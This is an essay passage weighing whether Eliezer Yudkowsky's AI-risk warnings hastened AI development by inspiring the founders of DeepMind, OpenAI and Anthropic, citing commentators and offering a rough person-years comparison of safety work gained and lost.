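If DeepMind and OpenAI would have started later without Yudkowsky, he may have hastened what he most fears. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in 2025 that this was his net effect, and Transformer's reviewer says that warnings about AI's power proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes the same charge against the whole movement and calls people who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. Altman has also said in posts that Yudkowsky sped up AI, but he meant it as a compliment.

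Some members of the movement accept the charge. In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes a LessWrong comment by habryka and Ben Pace, who think their community played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". They would prefer a world without the three companies, though they are quite uncertain. Cowen agrees about the influence but thinks it deserves respect.

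The argument needs more than a list of introductions, since introductions usually have substitutes. Its best version is about motives:

1. Yudkowsky convinces able people that superintelligence is possible and would matter more than anything else.
2. Some of them conclude that somebody will build it whatever they do.
3. They decide that it had better be them, because they at least understand the danger.
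4. Their companies compete, and each uses the others' progress as a reason to go faster.

*What just happened?* calls the middle of this sequence "jumping down the slippery slope". People think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and they end up contributing a great deal to it. A sequel, also titled *What just happened?*, examines how the three companies turned "alignment research" towards making AI more capable. Its author admits to having once downvoted a post about this for fear of alienating OpenAI. If others did the same, old forum posts understate how many people had doubts.

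Yudkowsky is less responsible for this than the movement is. Christiano developed learning from human preferences, which became a standard way of training chatbots, after rejecting Yudkowsky's agenda. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, although Yudkowsky thought founding the company had been a terrible mistake. He helped make such decisions possible, but they also depended on people who had heard his advice and disagreed with it.

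Nobody has good evidence about how much Yudkowsky affected the pace of AI. One LessWrong commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was. The commenter pointed out that introductory philosophy courses already covered thinking machines and that Deep Blue's chess victory had made them famous. Kurzweil and Moravec were also predicting when computers would match people. A critic of this view answered that technologies don't advance on a fixed schedule, and that solar power made little progress for decades while it lacked excitement and money. Another reader took a description of the effect as "quite large" to mean that it might be more than ten years.

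Even a small acceleration of dangerous AI could outweigh a long head start in safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky brought safety research forward by eleven years, with ten people working on it in each of those years, but also brought dangerous AI forward by one year, at a time when a thousand people work on safety. He would have added $11 \times 10 = 110$ person-years of safety work at the beginning and removed 1,000 at the end. The early start could still make up for the net loss of 890 person-years if it helped the later field to grow. If the field would otherwise have averaged 500 people over its last ten years, or 5,000 person-years in total, it would have to be about 18 per cent larger over that period because of him.

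Replies to the argument mostly concern what would have replaced the companies he influenced. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic hired safety researchers early, and their leaders have said publicly that AI could kill people on a huge scale. In their place, executives at Microsoft, Facebook or a trading firm might have spent those years assuring governments that the danger was imaginary. This is plausible, but the heads of AI companies may have become worried because their own systems impressed them, in which case other executives would have become worried too once their systems were as good.

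Another reply is that a later start could be more dangerous. In the LessWrong alternative history, firms discover the benefits of very large models only after hardware has become cheap, so training a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of the roughly hundred million it actually cost. Progress then comes much faster, leaving less time to notice problems. Shulman and Sandberg had worried about the same pattern in 2010. A commenter on *What just happened?* disagrees, arguing that AI's economic benefits would still have come eventually and that researchers would first have had more years to think, which extra staff can't fully replace.

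Yudkowsky's defenders can also separate his attempt to build a Friendly AI from his public warnings. The attempt probably did not speed up AI development, because the institute never came close to building one and DeepMind followed a different technical approach. The warnings probably did speed it up, but they also recruited the people who work on safety. He probably could not have reached Tallinn without also reaching someone like Brockman. Another commenter on *What just happened?* suspects that no realistic strategy would have done much better, since making AI more capable was always easier than making it safe.

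Anyone who gives Yudkowsky all the credit for the field and none of the blame for the AI race, or the reverse, has to explain why he was replaceable in only one of those roles. If other people would soon have warned about superintelligence, other people would probably soon have inspired its builders too.

Yudkowsky's absence would probably have delayed the safety field by more than it delayed AI. The show of hands at the 2008 AGI conference suggests that plenty of people wanted to build AGI whatever the danger. Far fewer wanted to spend their careers making it safe, so builders were probably easier to replace than people who would organise work on the danger. This favours him, but the calculation with 110 and 1,000 years of work applies here too, so a longer delay to the field doesn't by itself prove that he did more good than harm.
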